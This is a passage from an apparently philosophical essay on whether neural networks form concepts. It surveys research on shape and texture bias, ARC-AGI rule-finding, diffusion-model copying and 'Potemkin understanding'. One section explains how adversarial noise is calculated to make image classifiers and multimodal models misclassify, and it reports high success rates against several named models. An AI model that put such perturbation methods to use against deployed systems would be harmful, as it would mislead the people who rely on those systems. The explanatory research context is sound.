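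In many tests of trained systems, researchers find two features that occur together in training, separate them, and see which one the system follows. Cerella did much the same with his pigeons when he rearranged Charlie Brown's head, body and legs. The method suits a dispositional account, because what a network has learned includes what it would do with a green apple, even if it is never shown one. But a test can only compare features that somebody thought to separate. A network that calls the green apple a pear may also be using shape but giving colour more weight.

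Freiesleben lists the features a network could use to tell sweaters from shoes. It could use the shape that makes something a sweater, or cues that people also rely on, such as shoelaces. It could also use a fine texture typical of sweaters that people ignore, or something peculiar to the training pictures, such as the background. Even shoelaces are a shortcut, like the snow behind the wolves, because a slip-on is still a shoe. Since people rely on shoelaces too, using a shortcut does not prove that someone lacks a concept. How far the system depends on the shortcut matters more, as does whether it would stop using it when it conflicts with better evidence.

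### Shape and texture

In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues separated shape from texture with a program that redraws one photograph with the texture of another. One such picture showed a cat with the wrinkled grey skin of an elephant. People mostly called pictures like this a cat, while networks trained on ImageNet mostly called them an elephant. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), standard convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 classify by texture in 70 to 80 per cent of trials.

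This means that the category a network has formed may not be the one its label names. But this does not refute Buckner's account of abstraction, because a network that groups pictures by texture can still tolerate changes of position and pose.

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that ordinary vision networks still mainly follow texture when it conflicts with shape, and that networks trained with help from language shift markedly towards shape. Networks that generate pictures also tend to follow shape when researchers use them as classifiers. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes training that imitates the development of human sight by starting with blurred pictures that have little contrast or colour. Blurring removes fine texture and leaves outlines, which probably encourages the network to use shape.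 Networks that learn from instances therefore need not prefer texture, because their preference depends on what the pictures and the training make easiest to learn.

The usual way of scoring the test has serious faults. If a network gives the shape's label for *S* pictures and the texture's label for *T* pictures, its shape bias is

*S* / (*S* + *T*).

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network that recognises 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 per cent of shapes and 20 per cent of textures. A network can also raise its score just by becoming worse at recognising textures.

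The score also depends on which answers count. When every label they had learned was allowed, the convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues tested named the right shape for 4 per cent of Geirhos's pictures on average, and the right texture for 21 per cent. When the researchers considered only the categories on the test's own short list, those averages rose to 20 and 30 per cent. They give a shape bias of 16 per cent in the first case and 40 per cent in the second.

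Many of the pictures are also hard for people to recognise. In one, the texture of an elephant almost hides the shape of a keyboard. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify shapes and textures, and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. For Geirhos's pictures, agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. People may therefore have preferred shape in this test partly because they could not make out some of the textures.

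*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* reports that when researchers removed the conflicting texture from the background but kept it inside the object, ordinary networks' shape scores rose about as much as they do with special training to reduce reliance on texture. This gain came from changing only the pictures, so a higher score does not always mean that a network represents shape better.

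Kim and colleagues built a test with 6,000 pictures in 20 categories. Ten categories, such as hourglasses, are easiest to recognise by shape, and ten, such as strawberries, by texture. Convolutional networks recognised 46 per cent of the shapes and 63 per cent of the textures. These figures show that the networks can use both, but not exactly how much they prefer texture, because the two figures come from different categories.

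A network that always classified images by shape could still lack the concept of a dog. Shape predicts what people call things better than texture does, but a bronze statue can have the shape of a dog without being one.

### Adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, to make a system give a wrong answer. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues added faint noise to a photograph of a panda. People could not see any difference, but a network now classified the panda as a gibbon. In another case, a small printed patch made networks classify whatever was next to it as a toaster.

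To find such noise, researchers use the training procedure but keep the network fixed and calculate how to adjust the pixels to raise the score for "gibbon". A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers. If an invisible change to each number raises the score by 0.0001, all the changes together raise it by 15, which may be enough to change the answer.

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that a network fooled by altered pictures may still have learned something useful. They altered pictures, for instance of dogs, until a network classified them as something else, such as cats, and relabelled them accordingly. To a person, the result looked like a collection of dogs wrongly labelled as cats. But a new network trained only on such pictures did much better than chance on unaltered photographs. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that real pictures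 of cats also have. As Freiesleben explains, Ilyas and colleagues concluded that networks learn some features that people use and others that people do not use but that still predict the right answer.

Slightly altered pictures can also mislead more capable systems. In 2025 Zhaoyi Li and colleagues reported a success rate of over 90 per cent with such pictures against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues found in 2018 that alterations designed to fool networks also influenced people who saw the pictures for only a fraction of a second. People usually recover when they can look for longer, but an ordinary image classifier gives the same answer whenever it gets the same picture.

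#### Features that mean nothing to us

A feature that people do not notice may still be a sign of a real kind of thing. Astronomers identify the elements in a star by dark lines in its spectrum that the naked eye cannot see. In a 2020 article on adversarial examples, Buckner argued that the features Ilyas and colleagues found might be reliable objects of scientific study or artefacts of how deep networks process pictures. The work on adversarial examples alone does not show which. Boge also thinks that networks may develop proxies for useful scientific concepts that people lack.

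This is a good reply to the view that a system must use the features humans use to recognise a category. A bird that identified its predators by an ultraviolet pattern would not be making a mistake. The reply is a weaker defence of the network that classified a panda as a gibbon. The added noise did not turn the panda into a gibbon, so the pattern the network detected was at most a sign of gibbons. Freiesleben objects that the network gave this sign too much weight. Even if part of the panda has a texture typical of gibbons, its overall shape should outweigh that.

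He makes a similar point about lending. If people with more pets repay their loans more often, a model may use pets to predict repayment, but buying a pet does not make someone a better borrower. The feature is useful as long as nobody manipulates it. Someone who understood why it was useful would know when to stop relying on it, which is part of what Brandom's condition about inference requires. Adversarial examples are therefore better evidence that networks fail to detect when their cues are unreliable than that the cues are meaningless.

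### Same, different and inside

Two identical red circles have no shape or colour in common with two identical blue stars, yet both pairs are cases of *same*. A coin in a purse and a fish in a bowl are both cases of *inside*. A system cannot recognise such relations by looking for one feature that all the instances share. Recognising them in objects unlike any it trained on is better evidence of abstraction than recognising a dog in a new photograph.

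Convolutional networks can learn to label pairs of abstract shapes as same or different, but early results suggested that they learned little about sameness. *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory* (2023) describes an experiment by Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers. Their networks usually did well with new shapes that looked like the training shapes but tended to fail on pairs of lines or arrows, although the relation to be judged had not changed.

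*Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues, 2023) reports more success. It compares several network designs, kinds of earlier training and sets of shapes. Some transformers with suitable earlier training learned to judge whether shapes were the same, and did so almost perfectly on unfamiliar shapes. Networks transferred this ability best after training for the task on abstract shapes without colour or texture. This fits the example of the apples. If two matching shapes also match in colour, a network can answer correctly by comparing colours, and is less likely to learn anything that would help with plain outlines.

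*Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024) uses a harder test based on research with infants and animals. Each picture contains two pairs of objects, and the network must decide whether both pairs show the same relation. The correct answer is "same" if both pairs match or if both are mismatched, so the network has to compare relations as well as objects. The paper argues that vision transformers do represent relations between objects.

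The failure of the earlier networks therefore does not reflect a general limit on learning from instances. But only some neural networks transfer the relation, and only after suitable training, so it is too broad to say that neural networks "understand same and different". The tests also do not settle whether a network could meet Lopes's demand that a thinker represent individuals, because two shapes can match without being one and the same thing.

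### The rule behind a right answer

In most picture tests, a network gives only a label, and researchers have to infer which features it used. Language models can also state a rule, and a group that included Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute used these rules to find out how models solve abstract puzzles.

The puzzles are of a kind that François Chollet introduced in 2019 with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, later renamed ARC-AGI-1. Each one shows a few small coloured grids and a changed version of each. The solver must work out the rule behind the changes and apply it to a new grid. Chollet meant the puzzles to require only basic knowledge of things such as objects, number and space. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced a simpler collection of 480 tasks, 30 for each of 16 ideas, such as "same and different" or "inside and outside". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4,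 and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports that in the original ConceptARC study, people got 91 per cent right and GPT-4 got 25 per cent.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave the tasks to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models had one attempt at each task and had to state a rule as well as produce a grid. The researchers sorted the rules by hand. An *intended* rule used the idea that the puzzle was about, an *unintended* rule fitted all the examples but used something else, and an *incorrect* rule did not fit the examples. For the models, the table shows results when they received each grid as rows of digits, with one digit for each colour, and could run code. The human results use rules collected in the original study and count only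 first attempts.

| Solver | Right answers, % of tasks | Intended rule, % of right answers | Unintended rule, % | Incorrect rule, % | Unclassified, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| People | 73.0 | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

o3 did slightly better than people at producing the right grid, but about a fifth of its right answers came with an unintended rule. One puzzle required the solver to give the middle colour in a row. Claude's rule was, roughly, to sort the digits of the least common colours and give the second smallest. In a row with the digits 3, 5 and 9, the middle digit and the second smallest are both 5. In a row with 7, 2 and 4, the middle digit is 2 and the second smallest is 4. The digits were only labels for colours, so their order should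 have meant nothing.

In another puzzle, several shapes overlapped and the solver had to find the one at the bottom of the pile. Claude chose the shape whose visible cells filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This often works, because the shapes on top hide part of the one below, but it would fail if a naturally sparse shape lay on top.

It is sometimes hard to tell whether a rule misses the idea. In an "inside and outside" puzzle, Gemini's rule was to erase any magenta cell that touched a black region reaching the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues regard this as a substitute for the idea of containment, though "can reach the edge without crossing the outline" is close to a definition of "outside". The rule's weakness is that it checks only cells next to the black region. If a solid three-by-three magenta block lay outside the shape, applying the rule once would erase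 the rim and leave the middle cell. Four of the researchers independently classified 192 rules, and any two agreed on about 85 per cent on average, so the results do not depend on one person's judgement.

#### How people compare

Beger and colleagues report that about 7 per cent of people's right answers rested on unintended or incorrect rules, compared with about 27 per cent for o3. The comparison is uncertain because they could not classify nearly 19 per cent of the human rules. If all of those were unintended or incorrect, the human figure would be 26 per cent, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since people who write an unclear rule may still have understood the puzzle. If the unclassified rules resembled the others, the human figure would be about 9 per cent.

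People also saw coloured pictures, while the models saw digits. Someone given rows of digits might well notice that one digit is larger than another. Beger and colleagues accept this and say that nobody has tested it. They argue only that a high score does not show that a model reasons with the ideas the puzzles are about, and the table supports that claim regardless of what people would do with digits.

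When the models received pictures instead, their scores fell sharply. With computer code available, o3 got 29.2 per cent right, Claude 6.9 and Gemini 5.8. But all three stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid, and o3 stated it for 40 per cent of the tasks. The models often misread the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. Judging them only by their grids can therefore underestimate their grasp of an abstraction, as well as overestimate it.

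The researchers found that the models' stated rules matched the grids in over 90 per cent of the cases they examined, and in 98 per cent for o3 with digits. This makes the rules useful evidence, though a model might still state a different rule from the one it used. When the researchers gave each model 48 tasks three times, its rule fell into the same class all three times for only about 55 per cent of the tasks.

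That variation matters for a dispositional account. Across all the conditions that used digits, at least one of the three models found the intended rule for 454 of the 480 tasks. Together, the models could therefore find most of the intended rules, but they did not rely on them consistently. People use shortcuts too, but a person who recognises shoes by their laces shows that she has the concept of a shoe if she still calls a slip-on a shoe. Beger and colleagues did not test whether a model would abandon its shortcut in the same way, because each model had only one attempt at each task and received no correction.

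#### Replacing the digits

In a further experiment, Beger and colleagues kept the patterns in puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and the harder ARC-AGI-2 but removed the order of the numbers. They replaced each digit with a symbol, such as an exclamation mark for 0 and a question mark for 1. In two runs on ARC-AGI-1, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 77 and 81 per cent to 63 and 67 per cent. On ARC-AGI-2, they fell from about 23 per cent in both runs to 17 and 13 per cent.

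Beger and colleagues call these results preliminary and conclude that the model had become too closely adapted to digits. It may have used shortcuts based on their order, or it may have processed rows of unfamiliar symbols less accurately. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would distinguish between these explanations, because it would change the order of the digits but keep the notation familiar. The model solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with symbols, so it cannot have relied entirely on numerical shortcuts.

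### ARC-AGI results in 2026

Newer models can solve nearly all of the original test, ARC-AGI-1. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, published a verified score of 97.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the test's private puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent, but they were not typical. Beger and colleagues cite an average of 64 per cent for people on a somewhat easier public set.

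Google announced in February 2026 that Gemini 3.1 Pro had achieved a verified score of 77.1 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Between two and ten members of the public had tried each puzzle, and at least two had solved it. People can therefore solve every puzzle, but an average person might not solve them all.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, and the player has to discover the goal and the rules by acting. The best model scored about 0.5 per cent when the test came out in March 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results from September for OpenAI's newest model, each obtained with a different *harness*, the software that passes information between the game and the model.

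| Harness | What it keeps between the model's moves | Best score of GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that the model chooses to keep | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter | The model's earlier reasoning, with long conversations shortened | 99.9% |

The difference in memory has a large effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes similar changes for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its earlier reasoning. The network was the same, so the lower score was not evidence that training had failed to give it the ideas it needed. A person who forgot her reasoning after every move would also struggle to work out a game. The higher score is better evidence of what the model can do with a good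 memory, though the lower one is more useful for comparing it with other models under the same conditions.

ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, so it was not just trying moves until something worked. It also wrote down how the games worked as logical rules and invented a shorthand for planning. The model used its description of the game to decide what to do next, which is closer to what Price and Brandom expected of someone with a concept than giving a correct label is.

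A high score doesn't show whether a model's rules capture the intended concepts. A model might write that a player can push blocks, or that cells of a certain colour move when another cell is next to them. It could complete every level with either rule, but only the first would still apply if the colours changed. Beger and colleagues sorted rules for ConceptARC into intended and unintended ones, but ARC Prize's report describes Astra's rules without doing so. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the test's organisers also warn that its closed and predictable games leave out much of the real world's complexity.

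Some developers now build a check on such rules into the system. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* describes a system called Retrodict, which records every frame of a game and must show that a proposed rule fits the whole record before making another move. Another system, Tycho, tests its model of a game by trying to prove it wrong. Its developers report a score of 100 per cent on the public demonstration games, but ARC Prize has not verified that score. Such checks let a system detect its own mistakes, which is one of the conditions for having a concept. But they can reject a rule only if it conflicts with something the system has already seen. If every row so far had been like 3, 5 and 9, "the middle one" and "the second smallest" would both pass.

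## Tests of what trained systems can produce

A network that labels a green apple "apple" has passed something like the first of Price's two tests for having a concept. Programs that generate pictures seem likely to pass the second, thinking in absence. Given the prompt "a brown dog asleep on a lawn", such a program produces a realistic picture of a dog that never existed.

However, a search engine also produces a picture of a dog when no dog is present, by retrieving a stored photograph. An image generator would be doing little more if each of its pictures depended on only one or two training pictures. Researchers can check this by training the generator on different pictures and seeing whether its output changes. Price also expected people to use what they imagine in further thinking, such as working out whether a dog would fit in the car. A program that only makes pictures cannot do this,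 but researchers can test whether it also recognises what it draws. If drawing and recognising depend on the same ability, a system that can draw dogs should also be able to recognise them.

### From noise to a picture

Many image generators are *diffusion models*, which make pictures by removing noise. During training, a computer takes a photograph and changes every pixel by a random amount, so that it looks like the picture on a badly tuned television. The network receives the noisy version and has to estimate the original. Training reduces the average squared difference between the two, for noise of every strength from faint to overwhelming. The trained network can then help to make a new picture:

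1. The program fills a grid with random pixel values.
2. The network estimates what photograph might lie under this noise. Almost any photograph could, so its first estimate is a blur.
3. The program moves every pixel a little way towards the estimate, which leaves slightly less noise.
4. The network makes a sharper estimate from the result, and the program repeats the last two steps until no noise is left.

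If the generator works from descriptions, the network also receives the words at every step, and its estimates depend on them.

A perfectly trained network would produce only copies, as Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is a weighted average of the training pictures:

Σ*ᵢ* *wᵢxᵢ*, where *wᵢ* is proportional to exp(−|*y* − *xᵢ*|² / 2σ²).

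Here *y* is the noisy picture, *xᵢ* is a training picture, |*y* − *xᵢ*|² is the sum of the squared differences between their pixels, and σ is the strength of the noise. The weights add up to 1. Training pictures closer to the noisy picture get more weight, and this advantage grows as the noise falls.

Kamb and Ganguli's simplest example is a training set of two pictures, one all black and one all white. If black is −1 and white is +1, and the pixels of a noisy picture add up to 0.5, the picture is slightly closer to white. The formula then gives the white picture a weight of 73 per cent when σ² is 1, and 98 per cent when σ² is 0.25. The program therefore moves the pixels towards white, which raises their sum and gives white more weight at the next step, until the result is an exact copy of the white picture. With a million training photographs, the same feedback would produce a copy of one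 of them.

### Copies, patches and faces in general

Real diffusion models make many pictures that match nothing in their training data, so they must fall short of the perfect estimate. But they sometimes copy. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues took the captions of 350,000 pictures that occurred especially often in the training data of Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator. They had it make 500 pictures from each caption and found about a hundred near-copies of training pictures. This is a very small share, even though they looked where copying was most likely.

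In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) tested how copying depends on the number of training pictures. They trained two networks of the same design on sets of face photographs with no pictures in common, then started both from the same random noise and compared the results.

| Faces in each training set | What the two networks produced |
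|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Near-copies of faces from their own training sets |
| 1,000 | Faces similar to a training picture but distorted in places |
| 100,000 | Nearly the same new face, which resembled no picture in either set |

With 100,000 pictures, the networks cannot have been reproducing whole faces from memory, because neither had seen the other's pictures. What they had learned no longer depended on which faces they were trained on. This matters because a learner whose idea changes with the sample, as in the case of Locke's pale-skinned "man", has not yet generalized beyond it. But both sets came from one collection of celebrity photographs, so the networks may have learned what is typical of that collection rather than of faces in general. They also had the same design, which accounts for some of the agreement. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that such networks remove noise using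 wave-like patterns that follow the outlines in a picture, even for artificial pictures where other patterns would work better.

Kamb and Ganguli offer a more detailed explanation of where new pictures come from. A convolutional network estimates each pixel only from the pixels around it, and it treats a patch in much the same way wherever the patch appears. Each part of the picture can therefore come to match a different training patch, so the whole picture is a mosaic of such patches.

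In the black and white example, suppose that each pixel's estimate uses only the three-by-three block around it. The calculation is the same as before, except that it sums those nine pixels instead of the whole picture, so one region can turn black while another turns white. In the finished picture, every pixel has the majority colour of its block. A black stripe two pixels wide, running right across a white picture, meets this condition, but a stripe one pixel wide does not. A system trained on only two pictures can therefore produce a huge number of new ones.

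The theory predicts individual pictures well. Kamb and Ganguli calculated the mosaic that a given pattern of noise should produce, and compared it with the output of a trained network that started from the same noise. On four collections of small pictures, including handwritten digits, clothes and faces, the median *r*² for the best-predicted network was between 0.94 and 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect match. The theory also predicted some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process, each estimate depends on an area less than about five pixels wide, so distant parts of the picture develop into trouser legs independently.

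A system that makes something new out of old parts may still be imagining. Hume thought people imagine this way, and *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* recalls his example of the New Jerusalem, a city with golden streets and ruby walls. But someone who imagines that city is combining gold, streets and walls, which she can also think about separately, whereas the networks were combining scraps of texture and outline. A person who drew trousers with three legs could usually say what was wrong, but these networks had no way to represent the number of legs.

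This account also makes the agreement between Kadkhodaie's networks less impressive. Two large collections of faces contain very similar small patches, so networks that recombine patches would probably produce similar pictures whichever collection they were trained on. The agreement shows that the networks aren't replaying whole faces, but they could still be replaying fragments.

The mosaic theory is less accurate for networks that use attention, which lets distant parts of a picture affect one another. For one such network, the theory's median *r*² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the theory that the network only copies whole pictures. The network often seemed to form a coherent object, such as an animal, from the predicted mosaic. Kamb and Ganguli leave the role of attention to future work. Most current generators use attention, so the theory is less accurate for the systems whose pictures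 are most like what people imagine.

Artem Lukoianov and colleagues argued in 2025 that networks rely on nearby pixels mainly because those pixels are correlated in photographs, not because of the convolutional design. If so, even the networks' use of patches reflects something they learned about their training pictures. Tony Bonnaire and colleagues found in the same year that networks learn to make good new pictures early in training and begin to copy only if training continues for much longer. The time before copying began grew in proportion to the number of training pictures. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) cites 2026 work in which Zheng Dai and David Gifford argue that the outputs of diffusion models are often unattributable. That counts against copying, though a mosaic of patches from thousands of pictures would also be hard to attribute.

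The same generator can therefore copy a picture that appeared hundreds of times in its training data and produce a picture of a new dog from what thousands of dogs had in common. Similarly, a person can recite one poem by heart and write a different one. Because some outputs are copies, a picture alone is poor evidence of a general ability, but the copies do not show that the generator lacks one.

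### Recognising with an image generator

Generators that make pictures from captions can also classify pictures, although nobody trained them to. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, tested this with two diffusion models, Imagen and Stable Diffusion. They added noise to a test picture and had the model remove it several times, each time with a different caption, such as "A bad photo of a dog" or "A bad photo of a clock". They took the label whose caption brought the result closest to the original as the model's answer. A third generator, Parti, builds pictures piece by piece instead of removing noise, and it directly gives the probability of a picture for each caption. For Parti, they chose the caption that made the picture most probable.

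They compared the generators with ordinary classifiers on 17 collections of unusual pictures, such as sketches, silhouettes and blurred photographs. One collection was Geirhos's pictures with conflicting shapes and textures, on which people had a shape bias of 96 per cent.

| System | Shape bias, % | Right answers on all collections, % |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99 | 71 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93 | 69 |
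| Parti | 92 | 58 |
| ViT-22B, a very large classifier | 87 | 80 |
| ResNet-50, a standard classifier | 21 | 56 |
| ResNet-50, trained and tested with added noise | 78 | 43 |

The generators relied on shape about as much as people did. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) suggests a possible reason, which is that training penalises a generator for errors in every part of a picture. A network that only has to tell red apples from green pears can rely on colour alone, but one that has to draw them must also learn their shapes.

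But the last row of the table suggests that noise is a simpler explanation. Noise hides fine texture before it hides outlines, and adding it was enough to raise an ordinary classifier's shape bias from 21 to 78 per cent, though it also made the classifier less accurate. Noise cannot explain everything, because Parti scored 92 per cent without it. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) says it is unclear whether the advantages reported for diffusion models extend to other generators.

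Two of Jaini and colleagues' observations bear more directly on whether the abilities to produce and to recognise are linked. All three generators were much worse than people at recognising rotated objects, and they also struggled to draw an upside-down dog. When Imagen and Stable Diffusion were given the well-known drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit, they turned it into a left-facing duck or a right-facing rabbit, depending on the caption. A person can see the drawing in the same two ways. Hume similarly held that one image can serve for different thoughts, depending on the word that accompanies it.

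However, the match between drawing and recognising partly results from the method. The generator sorts a picture by trying to redraw it, so it could hardly recognise what it cannot draw. Even with Muse, another capable generator, the method did little better than chance. When Muse could not turn a picture into what the caption described, it tended to leave the picture nearly unchanged, which led the method to choose the wrong label. Jaini and colleagues accept that a different method might have worked.

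### Producing without recognising

Other experiments test producing and recognising separately, so that a system can succeed at one and fail at the other. West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that AI models can produce expert-looking work without the understanding that people need to do the same. In one version of each task, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to write a response, such as a summary of an article, and in the other they had to choose the right response from a list. On 10 of 13 collections of language tasks, at least one model did better than people at writing and worse at choosing, and on seven of them both models did.

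The gap between GPT-4 and people depended heavily on how subtle the errors in the wrong options were. GPT-4 chose the right summary every time when the wrong options were about something else entirely, but 19 per cent of the time when they were only subtly wrong. People remained highly accurate in the subtle cases.

West and colleagues also asked models questions about text they had just written. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spent years "sketching designs" for a house. When questioned about the story, it said the friends had sketched only one design. People who read the models' texts answered such questions better than the models did.

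The comparison is not entirely direct, because choosing from a list may demand more precision than writing a summary. Many summaries can be good enough, but a list has only one right answer. This cannot be the whole explanation, since people coped with the harder lists. But West and colleagues assumed, without measuring it, that people answer questions about their own writing almost perfectly.

The picture part of the study cannot test for a single ability, because Midjourney made the pictures and other systems had to recognise what was in them. A difference in skill between two systems does not show that making and recognising pictures are separate abilities within either one. The language results may also not hold for current models, since GPT-4 is several generations old.

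### Defining a concept and using it

Someone who can explain what a haiku is can usually recognise one and write one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. A person who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will make the same mistake in defining, recognising and writing one. A few well-chosen questions can therefore reveal whether a person understands the concept. If a model can misunderstand in ways that no person would, it might answer those questions correctly and still lack the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *Potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

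They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then set three tasks with the concepts a model had defined correctly:

- **Classifying:** deciding whether something is an example of the concept. The models were wrong about 27 per cent of the time.
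- **Generating:** producing an example that meets certain conditions. They failed 40 per cent of the time.
- **Editing:** changing something so that it becomes an example or stops being one. They again failed 40 per cent of the time.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then had to complete the third line of a poem whose first line ended in "out", and it chose "soft". When asked, it said that "soft" does not rhyme with "out".

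The study's rate of 0.55 for classifying is twice the share of wrong answers, scaled so that guessing scores 1. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this makes the failures look worse. The post halves the rates for all three tasks, but according to the study's table only the classification rates were scaled, so the other two should not be halved. Its stronger objection is that the study has no human baseline. Students often memorise definitions they cannot apply. The post's author nevertheless doubts that people would fail as often as the models.

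The labels for the psychological biases were also less reliable than those for rhyme schemes, because they depended on experts' judgments of 40 posts from an internet forum. A model could disagree with an expert about whether a stranger showed a bias and still understand the bias.

Mancoridis and colleagues also checked whether models were consistent. A model produced either an example of a concept or something that was not an example, and later had to say which it was. On average, the models contradicted themselves in about 11 per cent of cases. GPT-4o did so in 32 per cent, while o3-mini, a newer model that reasons before answering, did so in less than 2 per cent. This inconsistency is therefore not common to all language models.

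In another test, models wrote questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. The grades were wrong about 31 per cent of the time, and o3-mini did no better than average. Mancoridis and colleagues treat this as a minimum rate of Potemkin understanding, but some of the wrong grades could be ordinary slips. In their example, Claude worked out that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, then marked this correct answer wrong. A person could make the same mistake by losing count of generations, without having a different concept of a cousin.

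*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (July 2026) reports a related mismatch. Researchers altered definitions of technical terms and asked models whether the definitions were correct. For 69 of the altered definitions, no model found the fault. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one simpler model rejected.

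Some of these errors may come from charitable reading. In one definition, a standby part starts working when a failure occurs, with no requirement that the failure be in the main part. A human engineer might assume that requirement without noticing it was missing. Other cases are harder to explain this way, because the model's reasoning mentioned the fault and the model accepted the definition anyway.

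### How large a gap would matter

People, too, may be able to recognise, define or produce a thing without being able to do all three. In 1979 Raymond Nickerson and Marilyn Adams asked Americans to draw a penny from memory. Of eight features, such as the direction Lincoln faces, people typically remembered and placed three correctly. When others had to find the real design among 15 drawings, fewer than half succeeded, though all of them could presumably pick out a penny from a handful of change. So people, like GPT-4, can be misled by subtly wrong options, even when the thing is familiar.

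Brain injury can separate recognising objects from picturing them even more sharply. In the 1990s Marlene Behrmann and colleagues studied a man known as C.K., who could no longer recognise most objects by sight but could draw them from memory in detail. He later could not recognise his own drawings. He could still identify objects by touch, so he had not lost the concepts. People with aphantasia have the opposite difficulty, and may recognise dogs easily but be unable to picture one.

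Each way of using a concept also requires other skills, such as controlling a pencil or analysing what the eyes see. A difference in scores, however large, therefore could not show that a system lacks a single concept behind both uses. A model might fail 40 per cent more often at drawing hands than at recognising them because hands are hard to draw. A much smaller gap would be stronger evidence if the model consistently followed one rule when it sorted haikus and another when it wrote them.

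Checking whether successes and failures occur on the same items is more informative. Suppose a model gets 60 per cent of the items right in each of two tasks. If both results depend on the same knowledge, it should get close to 60 per cent of the items right in both tasks. If the results are unrelated, that figure should be about 36 per cent, which is 60 per cent of 60 per cent.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, using models that can both answer questions about pictures and make pictures. They asked 646 questions that a model could answer either in words or with a picture. For example, a model might have to name the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude* or make a picture of him. The models usually did better in words, the reverse of what West and colleagues found.

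The table gives results for Bagel, one of the models. The fourth column shows the overlap expected if success in words were independent of success in pictures.

| Type of question | Right in words, % | Right in pictures, % | Right in both if unrelated, % | Actually right in both, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 88.2 | 58.5 | 51.6 | 52.2 |
| Following instructions | 59.2 | 75.7 | 44.8 | 46.4 |

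Bagel's successes in words and in pictures overlapped hardly more than they would if they were unrelated. This is evidence against a single body of knowledge behind both, although a picture can also fail because the model draws badly. A larger overlap would not have proved that the knowledge was shared, because two separate systems can succeed on the same questions just because some questions are easier. Wang and colleagues combined two separate OpenAI models, one for words and one for pictures. On 51 per cent of the reasoning questions, both models were right, compared with the 41 per cent expected if their results were unrelated.

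Wang and colleagues therefore also used a more direct test. They taught models new facts, or corrected old ones, through words alone or pictures alone, then tested them in both forms. Training in one form often had little effect on the other, where the old fact tended to remain. A child who draws spiders with six legs will probably add two more after reading that they have eight. If she says that spiders have eight legs but keeps drawing six, she has learned the sentence without yet connecting it to what she draws.

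## Evidence from inside trained systems

Researchers who have a copy of a neural network can record every number it calculates, change some of them, and see what the network does differently. They can't look inside a child's head to see whether what she says about spiders and what she draws depend on the same knowledge.

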